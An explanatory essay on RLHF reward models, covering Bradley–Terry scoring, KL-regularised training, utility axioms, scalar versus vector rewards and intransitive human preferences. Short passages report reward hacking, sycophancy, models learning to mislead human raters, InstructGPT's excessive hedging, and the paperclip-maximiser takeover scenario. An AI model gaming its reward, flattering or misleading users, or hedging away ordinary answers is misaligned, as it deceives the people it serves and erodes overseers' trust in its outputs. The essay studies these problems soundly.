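# Whether one reward score can capture human preferences, and whether it teaches chatbots to sound authoritative rather than be correct

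## What is a reward model, and what are the two objections to it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people will like that answer. Chatbot developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit the reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described RLHF as the primary strategy for fine-tuning large language models before release. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the predominant method of alignment, the effort to make such models behave as people intend.

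The method exists because for many requests nobody can write down what a good answer is. In *The Nature of Preferences*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The first question has a right answer, so developers can compute a verifiable reward by checking replies against it. For the poem, they have to ask people which version is better.

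Critics make two objections to reward models. The first is that human preferences have too many dimensions, and depend too much on context, for any single number to rank answers as people do. The second is that the people who compare answers favour answers that sound authoritative, so a chatbot trained on their choices learns to sound authoritative rather than to be correct.

### From comparisons to a score

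RLHF starts from a language model that can already produce passable answers. Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person called a rater chooses the best one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The rater picks the polite answer, and developers add the pair to the dataset, labeled with that choice.

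Raters compare answers instead of marking them out of ten because people struggle to make consistent fine distinctions on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, and also found that comparisons were almost as useful. The format came from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched two short clips of behaviour and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the incomparable pairs, so the reward model was not trained on people's refusals to rank.

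InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, has the best-documented early chatbot pipeline. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and gave them between four and nine answers to rank for each prompt. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this part of the dataset yielded far more than 33,000 comparisons.

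To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives about 62%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an economic model of choice, in which the rater perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Under this model, each answer has one correct score, and every departure from it in a rater's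 choices is noise.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the penalty is about 1.31, and the procedure raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

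The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. The formula also determines the predicted result of comparisons that no rater has made. Suppose raters prefer A to B 62% of the time and B to C 62% of the time. The two gaps of 0.5 add up to 1, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C 73% of the time. But real raters might choose A over C only 55% of the time, or might choose C more often than A, and then no three scores could match all three results.

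In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data with 72% accuracy, and those of other raters with just under 70%. A single score therefore predicted a rater's choice roughly as often as another rater would have agreed with it. The models still got more than a quarter of the choices wrong, and these figures alone do not show how much of that was due to carelessness and how much to real differences in what people wanted.

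### Training against the score

The last step needs no raters. The chatbot in training, which researchers call the policy because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers, produces an answer to a prompt; the reward model scores it; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective in a form that keeps its two parts apart:

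maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers y that the policy π gives to a prompt x. The second part penalizes the policy for differing from the base model π_base, the model from which this stage of training starts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy is than the base model to give an answer, averaged over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the base model would rarely give.

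The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A small β penalises drift heavily and keeps the policy close to the base model, while a large β lets the reward dominate. Many papers instead multiply the KL term by β, so a large β means weak pressure. Ziegler et al., Ouyang et al., and Raheja and Pochhi's *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) use this notation.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(β·r), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often, and one scores 0.5 higher because 62% of raters prefer it. The policy gives that answer 62% of the time when β is 1, matching the raters' share, and 92% of the time when β is 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore become near-uniform in the chatbot's answers, whether the preference is for accuracy or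 for something else.

Training includes a KL penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what its raters saw. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied RLHF to summaries of online posts, gives this as one of its reasons for using the penalty. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models often learn to output nonsense that scores well. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward while doing worse at what the reward was supposed to measure.

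### From utility to reward

The idea that one number can stand for what people want is much older than language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) begins its history with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be measured on one scale of pleasure and pain. Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (1931) made the idea quantitative. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, a single utility function can represent them. Economists still rely on this theorem.

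The word "reward" comes instead from psychologists who studied animal learning and used it for whatever makes an action more likely to recur. Control engineers were minimising quantities such as the energy a machine consumes, and in the 1950s Richard Bellman gave them an equation for finding the course of action with the best total over time. Reinforcement learning combined the psychologists' word with the engineers' mathematics. It had its great successes in games and control, where the designer knows the score or can measure it. RLHF applies the same algorithms to a score for text, which developers have to estimate from people's choices.

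Lambert and colleagues object that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing. A cost in control theory is a stable function of what the machine does, whereas a person's preference can shift over an afternoon of labelling or with the layout of the screen. They write that modelling preferences is "at best compressing a multi-reward environment to a single function representation".

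### The objection about representation

That remark is the core of the objection to a single score. In the course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what a reward model has to combine into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the influence of the interface. Casper and colleagues distinguish two versions of this objection. First, a reward function may be unable to capture even one person's values, which depend on context and change over time. Second, a single function cannot represent a diverse society; when raters differ, current techniques treat the disagreement as noise and the majority wins. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, also notes that standard pipelines still encode preferences as a single reward or a binary label, which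 obscures trade-offs that vary with context.

A single number can reflect many qualities, so the length of Lambert's list does not show that one number must fail. Someone looking for a flat may care about rent, light, noise and the distance to work, and still be able to rank ten flats. If she trades these qualities off consistently, a single score can reproduce her ranking exactly. Using the Bradley–Terry model also doesn't commit anyone to the view that human values are a number. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a convenient approximation to a complicated process.

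So the objection holds only if people sometimes order answers in a way that no assignment of scores can reproduce. Showing that human values are rich is not enough. Intransitive preferences would be one such case. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then the score r(A) would have to be greater than itself. Preferences that depend on context would be another, since the same rater might choose differently between the same two answers to the same prompt for reasons that appear nowhere in the text.

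*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a related but narrower objection that if the reward is a weighted sum of several qualities, a high enough score for helpfulness can offset a severe breach of safety. This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a neural network that returns one number doesn't have to use one. It could in principle give every dangerous answer a lower score than every safe one, though ordinary comparison data may not teach it to do so.

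### The objection about evidence

Even if one number could reproduce raters' choices exactly, it would also reproduce their mistakes. If people are more easily impressed by an answer that begins "Certainly" than by one that begins "I think", a perfect reward model will tend to score the "Certainly" answer higher. This objection is about whether raters' choices show which answer is correct, and it would apply equally to a reward with several numbers per answer if the same people supplied the ratings.

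Assertiveness is how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is correct. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" lower it, and boosters such as "I'm certain" raise it. An error is a mistake in what the answer claims, so a wrong answer can be assertive ("The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney") and a correct one can be hedged ("I think it may be Canberra").

Calibration connects the two. A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers, so a single confident mistake does not disprove it. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a chatbot that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth.

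Sycophancy is a separate problem, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues measure it by how often a model endorses a false belief that the user has signalled. A sycophantic answer can be unassertive. For example, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* found that chatbots wrongly admitted to mistakes. The study also found that, in comparison data released by Anthropic, agreement with the user's beliefs strongly predicted which answer raters chose, and that truthfulness and assertiveness predicted it too. Evidence that RLHF makes models sycophantic therefore does not by itself show that it makes them overconfident.

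The objection about evidence depends on three claims, and each needs its own proof: that raters favour assertive answers, that reward models learn this preference, and that chatbots show it after training.

Confident answers may also be right more often, so a rater who knows nothing about a subject could be reasonable to use confidence as a clue. To show that raters are biased towards confidence, an experiment has to vary the wording while holding correctness fixed, or show that raters choose confident wrong answers over hedged correct ones.

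A reward model could favor confident wording for more than one reason. Casper and colleagues point out that if confident wording and correct answers go together in the base model's output, a reward model will learn that sounding confident is good. This could happen even if raters cared only about accuracy.

Testing how RLHF affects a chatbot requires comparing the same model before and after RLHF, because a confident mistake might have another cause. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, for example, blames such mistakes on predicting an answer in one shot, with no chance to ask for clarification. The comparison also has to separate changes in accuracy from changes in manner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tests the most worrying possibility, that models earn higher rewards by getting better at convincing people they are right even when they are wrong.

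Training a chatbot with a reward model does not necessarily make it sound more confident. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their raters to reward epistemic humility, and InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, given the size and density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin. They suspected that raters had tended to reward hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

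## When can preferences be written as a single number?

A rater can score each answer with a single number, however many qualities she weighs, if she can put any two answers in order and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She can then line the answers up from worst to best and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Economists call such a numbering a utility function.

In RLHF, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, because training raises the policy's expected reward, which is an average. A question about a medicine might have three possible answers: a full and correct one, a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, and one that recommends a dangerous dose. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, a policy that gives the full answer half the time and the dangerous one the other half averages 2, the same as a policy that always suggests the pharmacist. With scores of 3, 2 and −1,000, it averages −498.5,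 even though both sets of scores rank the three answers identically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when a single set of numbers can correctly rank policies as well as answers.

### The four axioms

Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A chatbot's policy is a lottery over answers. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the four axioms with apples, bananas and chocolate, but the axioms apply just as well to a chatbot's answers.

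Completeness requires that for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone comparing a frank reply to a bereaved user with a gentle one can find them equally good, but completeness rules out finding them impossible to compare, which people could do in the 2017 study of robots and games.

Transitivity means that preferences can't go in a circle. If a rater likes a short summary at least as much as a medium one, and the medium one at least as much as a long one, they must also like the short one at least as much as the long one.

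Under the independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change the preference between them. Suppose a cook prefers recipes in grams to recipes in cups. Two chatbots both reply "please try again later" 30% of the time, and otherwise one gives grams and the other cups. The cook must prefer the chatbot that gives grams, even if the 30% becomes 90%. Bowling and colleagues note that this axiom was once a reason for scepticism about the whole theory.

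If a person prefers the full answer about the medicine to the suggestion to ask a pharmacist, and prefers that suggestion to the dangerous answer, continuity requires a break-even probability p. At that probability, the person is indifferent between always getting the suggestion and taking a gamble that gives the full answer with probability p and the dangerous one otherwise. The break-even p may be 0.999999, but a person with this ranking who refuses the gamble at any risk above zero, however small, violates the axiom.

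The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average u:

u(lottery) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ

The utilities come from the break-even points. If the dangerous answer has utility 0 and the full answer has utility 1, a break-even probability of 0.999 gives the pharmacist suggestion a utility of 0.999. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive constant leaves the preferences they represent unchanged.

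A reward model may not have found a suitable utility function even if one exists. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, while a gap in utility reflects how much risk a person would take to get the better outcome. If 95% of raters choose a reply without a typo over the same reply with one, the score gap is about 2.9. The gap is the same if 95% choose a safe dose over a dangerous one and the other 5% choose the dangerous one because they missed the error. RLHF then averages these scores as though they were utilities. Asking raters about risks, or about how much better one answer is, could correct this and would still produce a single number.

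### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning generally, an agent acts many times and receives a reward after each step. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one such reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, and by then David Abel had already helped to prove exactly when it holds.

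Bowling and colleagues give that proof. They define a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. If the preference obeys the four axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be set to the change in utility that the step produced. These rewards add up to the total change in utility, but computing them may require a perfect memory of everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues therefore ask when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, is enough.

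The answer is a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. For each possible step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that putting t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the gap between them by γ(t):

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of lotteries, so it does not presuppose utilities. They prove that a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

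A preference for consistent spelling shows what the fifth axiom excludes. Suppose an editor accepts "colour" followed by "grey", and "color" followed by "gray", but no mixture of British and American forms. If the reward depends only on the word just written, the reward for "grey" has to be higher than the reward for "gray" after "colour" and lower after "color". No pair of numbers meets both conditions, and discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks the gap without reversing it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) contains an abstract version of this case and another in which the designer cares what a policy would do in a situation it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues set the second case aside because the two policies being compared produce identical histories.

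Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, found exactly when one Markov reward with a pass mark can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. It can do so if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies matches a mixture of unacceptable ones in how often it takes each action in each state. The reward fails in the spelling case because choosing between the two consistent replies by coin toss produces each of the four words exactly as often as choosing between the two mixed replies the same way.

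Using several rewards, each with its own pass mark, requires only the weaker condition that no single unacceptable policy matches a mixture of acceptable ones. Two rewards are enough for the editor. One requires at least one of the words "color" and "grey", and the other requires at most one. Each consistent reply contains exactly one of these words, while the mixed replies contain both or neither. So a vector reward can express some goals that a scalar Markov reward cannot.

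This advantage matters little when a whole reply gets one score. The reward model in ordinary RLHF reads the finished text, including both words, so it can give consistent replies 1 and mixed ones 0. The fifth axiom restricts how a goal can be divided into rewards for separate steps, and here there is only one step, so the other four axioms are enough. The fifth would matter if developers scored each turn of a long conversation in isolation and added up the scores, because a request for clarification is welcome the first time but tiresome the fourth. They could avoid this problem by letting the reward model read the conversation so far.

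The theorem also assumes that the goal is coherent. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the psychological evidence that people's choices break the axioms, but say they are concerned with how to express goals, not how people behave. Developers who fit a reward model to people's choices cannot set that evidence aside as easily.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

A year before that theorem appeared, in *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, proposed the bolder hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities, from perception to language. They imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation. They write that when an agent has several objectives, a scalar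 reward can represent "weighted combinations" of them.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), written in reply, accepts that reward can account for some abilities, such as imitation, but denies that one number per step is adequate for an agent with conflicting objectives. It objects in particular to weighted combinations, because some good compromises are not optimal under any set of weights. In the small example below, three possible answers are scored from 0 to 1 for accuracy and for brevity, with weights of w for accuracy and 1 − w for brevity.

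| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Weighted sum | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but endless | 1 | 0 | w | 0 |
| Short but wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0 |
| Roughly right and fairly short | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Whatever w is, either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme answers always beats the compromise. A user who wants a usable answer would choose the compromise, and no weights will make a weighted sum match that choice. But the last column, min(accuracy, brevity), is also a single number per answer, and the compromise scores highest on it, so the failure comes from linear weighting. A neural-network reward model can learn something like the last column, provided that raters' choices reflect it.

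A later essay by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, concedes that a non-linear scalar can get round the problem with weights, but says it creates others. When an agent collects points on each objective over many steps, the non-linear formula can't be applied until the end, so the agent gets no reward along the way and learns slowly. It also has to keep track of its points so far to choose well. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) adds that non-linear preferences break the additivity on which many reinforcement learning methods rely. These problems are serious for a robot but much smaller for a chatbot whose reply gets one score at the end anyway.

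They also make a point that applies directly to chatbots: a formula such as min(accuracy, brevity) gives different results depending on whether the averaging comes before or after it. If a policy tosses a coin to choose between the endless answer and the wrong one, each answer scores 0 under the formula, so the policy's average score is 0. If the qualities are averaged first, the policy has 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, so the formula returns 0.5, which beats the compromise. A reward attached to each answer can only be averaged after the formula is applied.

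The right procedure depends on who bears the result. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traveller who makes the same journey every day and may want to balance cost against comfort over many trips, or on each trip separately. Chatbot users usually need the balance in each answer, because someone who received the short wrong answer gains nothing from another user's long correct one. In that case, the right procedure is to score each answer first, as RLHF does.

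### Strict priorities and the argument from safety

Vamplew and colleagues give a stronger counterexample, lexicographic ordering, which ranks options as a dictionary orders words. Such an ordering might always put the safer answer first and use helpfulness only to break ties. If safety and helpfulness can both vary continuously, no real-valued score reproduces this ordering. The score would need a separate interval of numbers for each level of safety, to cover the range from unhelpful to helpful. Each interval would contain a fraction that lies in none of the others. There are more levels of safety than there are fractions, so the intervals cannot all exist.

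When safety has only two levels, safe and unsafe, a single number can rank individual answers with safety first. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and safe answers get 10 extra points, every safe answer outranks every unsafe one. But the average score can still favor a less safe policy. A policy that is always safe, with helpfulness of 0.85, averages 10.85, while one with helpfulness of 1 that is unsafe one time in a hundred averages 10.9. Raising the safety bonus to 1,000 reverses this result, but the riskier policy wins again if it is unsafe only one time in ten thousand. For any finite bonus, a more helpful policy can score higher if its risk is small enough.

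A strict priority for safety breaks continuity, and it is not obvious that a sensible person would object. Almost any reply about medicines, cars or cookery carries some tiny chance of harm. If refusing could lower that chance, a chatbot that gave safety strict priority would have to refuse nearly everything. A developer who wants a useful product has accepted a trade-off, even if she weights safety a million times more heavily than usefulness. Strict priorities can still be represented mathematically. Bowling and colleagues cite Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions.

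Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single reward is dangerous even where it is enough to produce intelligence. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They say that adding objectives for safety and ethics would make such outcomes less likely, and that designers would find it easier to state those objectives separately than to devise one formula that covers everything.

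However, the pebble reward is dangerous because it omits everything except pebbles, and a scalar reward need not omit anything. A vector reward also does not remove the need for a single ranking. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a multi-objective agent still converts its rewards into one value when it acts, but it does so internally, after receiving them separately.

Keeping the rewards separate until then lets developers change the balance between objectives without starting again, and see how the agent traded one against another. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it smashed a vase. An agent with one reward could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, while an agent with several could report that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. This is a good reason to build systems with several rewards,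 but it does not show that one number cannot represent the preference.

### Limits on an average

A rule about the average over many answers is harder to write as a single number. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, proves that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective and risk-averse tasks. Bowling and colleagues accept that such tasks exist and ask which axiom each one violates. The dispute is therefore about whether a preference that violates an axiom should count as a goal.

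The main example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has two rewards, and the aim is to maximise the average of one while keeping the average of the other at or above zero. The paper gives it as a table of abstract payoffs, but a company's budget for running a chatbot can illustrate it. The first number is usefulness and the second is money left over. A costly, useful reply scores (1, −1), a cheap, plain one scores (0, 1), and a costly one that turns out useless scores (0, −1). The company wants to maximise average usefulness while keeping average spending within budget.

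Suppose the company can either give the useful reply half the time and the plain one half the time, or always give the useful reply. The half-and-half policy averages (0.5, 0), which is within budget. The always-useful policy averages (1, −1), which is not, so the company prefers half-and-half. If half of all users instead get the plain reply regardless of the policy, the half-and-half average becomes (0.25, 0.5) and the always-useful average becomes (0.5, 0). Both are now within budget, and the company prefers the always-useful policy. This reversal violates independence, because the only change was to mix the same reply into both policies in the same proportion.

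Continuity fails as well. A policy that splits evenly between the useless reply and the plain one averages (0, 0), which is worse than half-and-half but better than overspending. Mixing half-and-half with any amount of the always-useful policy breaks the budget, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as the (0, 0) policy. The published version of this argument uses the plain reply as the option that breaks the budget, although that reply's second payoff is positive. The argument works if the always-useful policy replaces it.

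Merging the two rewards by giving money a fixed value in units of usefulness fails in general, as Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. If each unit of money is worth λ units of usefulness, the useful reply earns 1 − λ and the plain one earns λ. When λ is below 0.5, the best policy always gives the useful reply and overspends; when λ is above 0.5, it always gives the plain one and leaves money unspent. At exactly 0.5, every mixture earns the same, so the reward gives the policy no reason to choose the half-and-half mixture over one that breaks the budget. Szepesvári describes a method that keeps adjusting λ during training in response to how the policy is doing, so the policy has a single reward at each moment, but that reward changes over time.

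The KL penalty in RLHF reduces the problem by penalizing extreme policies, so the policy no longer jumps from one reply to the other as the constraint's weight passes 0.5. If the base model gives the two replies equally often, a weight of 0.5 produces an even split and meets the limit exactly. If the base model instead gives the useful reply 80% of the time and β is 5, the weight has to be higher. The best policy multiplies each reply's base probability by e^(5 × reward) and then rescales, so the split is even when the plain reply's reward is about 0.28 higher than the useful one's, which happens at a weight of about 0.64. One fixed score can therefore keep an average within a limit, but developers have to recalculate the weight whenever the base model, the mix of prompts or β changes.

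Bowling and colleagues think the fault lies with the preference. They point out that a constrained objective can make the best continuation depend on things that could have happened but did not. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a conversation gets a reply that uses a lot of a limited resource or one that uses little. Before the flip, the plan is within the limit because the two replies' average use is below it. If the coin selects the reply that uses more, that reply exceeds the limit when judged from that point on. Bowling and colleagues argue that a goal that changes merely because one possible outcome has happened is much harder to defend than rejecting independence.

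This is persuasive for a single agent with one history. But for a company that runs a chatbot, the other branches are other people's conversations, which actually happen. The company can coherently set a budget across a million replies, or want its chatbot to recommend a range of restaurants instead of sending everyone to the same one. A score for each reply cannot by itself make such variety strictly better than repetition, since the average score of a mixture never exceeds the score of its best member. A score for the whole batch of replies could, and a preference between batches need not violate any of the four axioms. Ordinary RLHF scores replies one at a time, so any variety left in the policy comes from ties between scores or from the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a base model that was already varied.

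## Can one score follow preferences that shift with context?

A reward model can follow a preference that changes with context, as long as the context is in the prompt. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. When she has time, she prefers an answer that explains why each step works, but with guests due in ten minutes she prefers two lines of instructions. If she mentions the guests, the reward model can score the short answer higher, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Otherwise her prompt is the same in both situations, so each answer gets the same score in both.

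A user's mood, her expertise and what is at stake can all be missing from the prompt. Developers can supply some of this context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting users select a mode, or describing the situation in a system prompt, the text a developer puts before a conversation. The paper warns that a system whose rewards depend on context may have an incentive to manipulate that context.

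It is harder to make the score account for the other answer on a rater's screen. If she likes an answer less because of the one shown beside it, its score would have to depend on the answer it is compared with, so it would no longer have a single score.

Missing context can also make a person's consistent preferences look circular. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. In 20 out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She always picks whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, which is one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays.

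A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give all three places the same score and predict 50% for every pair, missing her strong preference on each of the three days. If the prompt includes the day, a single score equal to the negative of the distance reproduces every choice she makes.

### How a cycle can arise without a change of context

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a rule that produces a cycle of preferences even if the person's situation and tastes never change. For example, a rater comparing chatbot answers might care most about accuracy but know that she can't judge it finely. If two answers differ by only one mark for accuracy, she ignores the difference and picks the more readable one.

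| Answer | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 9 |
| Middling | 7 | 7 |
| Technical | 8 | 5 |

She prefers the plain answer to the middling one and the middling answer to the technical one, both times for readability. But she prefers the technical answer to the plain one because it scores two marks higher for accuracy. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce all three choices. Raheja and Pochhi give the same general explanation for such cycles, that different attributes dominate different comparisons.

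The rule can be reasonable. In Tversky's version, an employer treats applicants as equally bright if their IQ scores are within three points of each other, because the test is not reliable enough to tell them apart.

Cycles can also arise when a rater takes every quality into account. Tversky considered people who compare two options one quality at a time, weigh each difference and add up the results. He proved that with three or more qualities, their preferences are free of cycles only if they weight each difference in proportion to its size. Someone who gives a large difference in accuracy more than its proportional weight will have a cycle among some set of options. He expected people to compare options this way when the qualities come up one after another, as when election candidates take turns addressing each issue. Raters who use a checklist to compare two answers first on accuracy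 and then on tone are in a similar position.

### Tversky's experiments

In his first experiment, Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step down in prize came with a slightly better chance of winning. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better odds when they were far apart.

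Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose first choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and five of the six had cycles that were statistically significant by Tversky's test. One student chose the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when comparing adjacent gambles, yet chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

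In the second experiment, Tversky showed 36 students pairs of college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and told them that intellectual ability mattered most. He again kept only those who seemed likely to produce cycles, 15 this time, and gave them profiles spaced to suit the differences they had tended to ignore. About 31% of the triples they judged were cyclic, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences plus random variation.

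None of the 15 had noticed, and a few flatly denied it until they saw the record. But Tversky had picked the people and the options to produce cycles. He wrote that he was asking whether reliable cycles can occur and under what conditions, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. When he widened the gaps in probability between the gambles, only six of 36 new students passed his screening test, compared with 13 for the original set.

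### Noise, changing moods or a real cycle?

Random slips can produce cycles even if a rater has a stable score for every answer. If three answers have equal scores and she judges each pair once, choosing at random, she will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If the scores are 0, 1 and 2, the Bradley–Terry model still predicts a cycle about 13% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% to 15.3% for three language models that judged long answers, and noise alone could account for rates of that size.

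Raters do disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This could reflect mistakes or changed preferences. Leaving ties aside, a rater whose scores never change but who mistakenly picks the lower-scoring answer 20% of the time would agree with herself 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A rater who makes no mistakes but changes her preference on 32% of the pairs would get the same result. Consistency was especially low when people had called one answer only slightly better, and the researchers tested their models only on the clearer judgements.

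Repeating each comparison many times averages out the slips, as Tversky did, but it doesn't rule out changes of mood. The advisor's majority choices form a cycle although she has a clear ranking every day. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If a person always has some consistent ranking, which may vary from one occasion to the next, then for any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

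To see why, suppose a man picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If his ranking is consistent on each occasion, then at least 80% of the time he ranks A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. If he picks A over C only 70% of the time, no mixture of consistent rankings can explain his choices, even though he usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C. The advisor's figures add up to exactly 1, so she passes the test.

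With this test, Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and two additional sets of gambles. One of these students had statistically significant violations, in two of the three sets.

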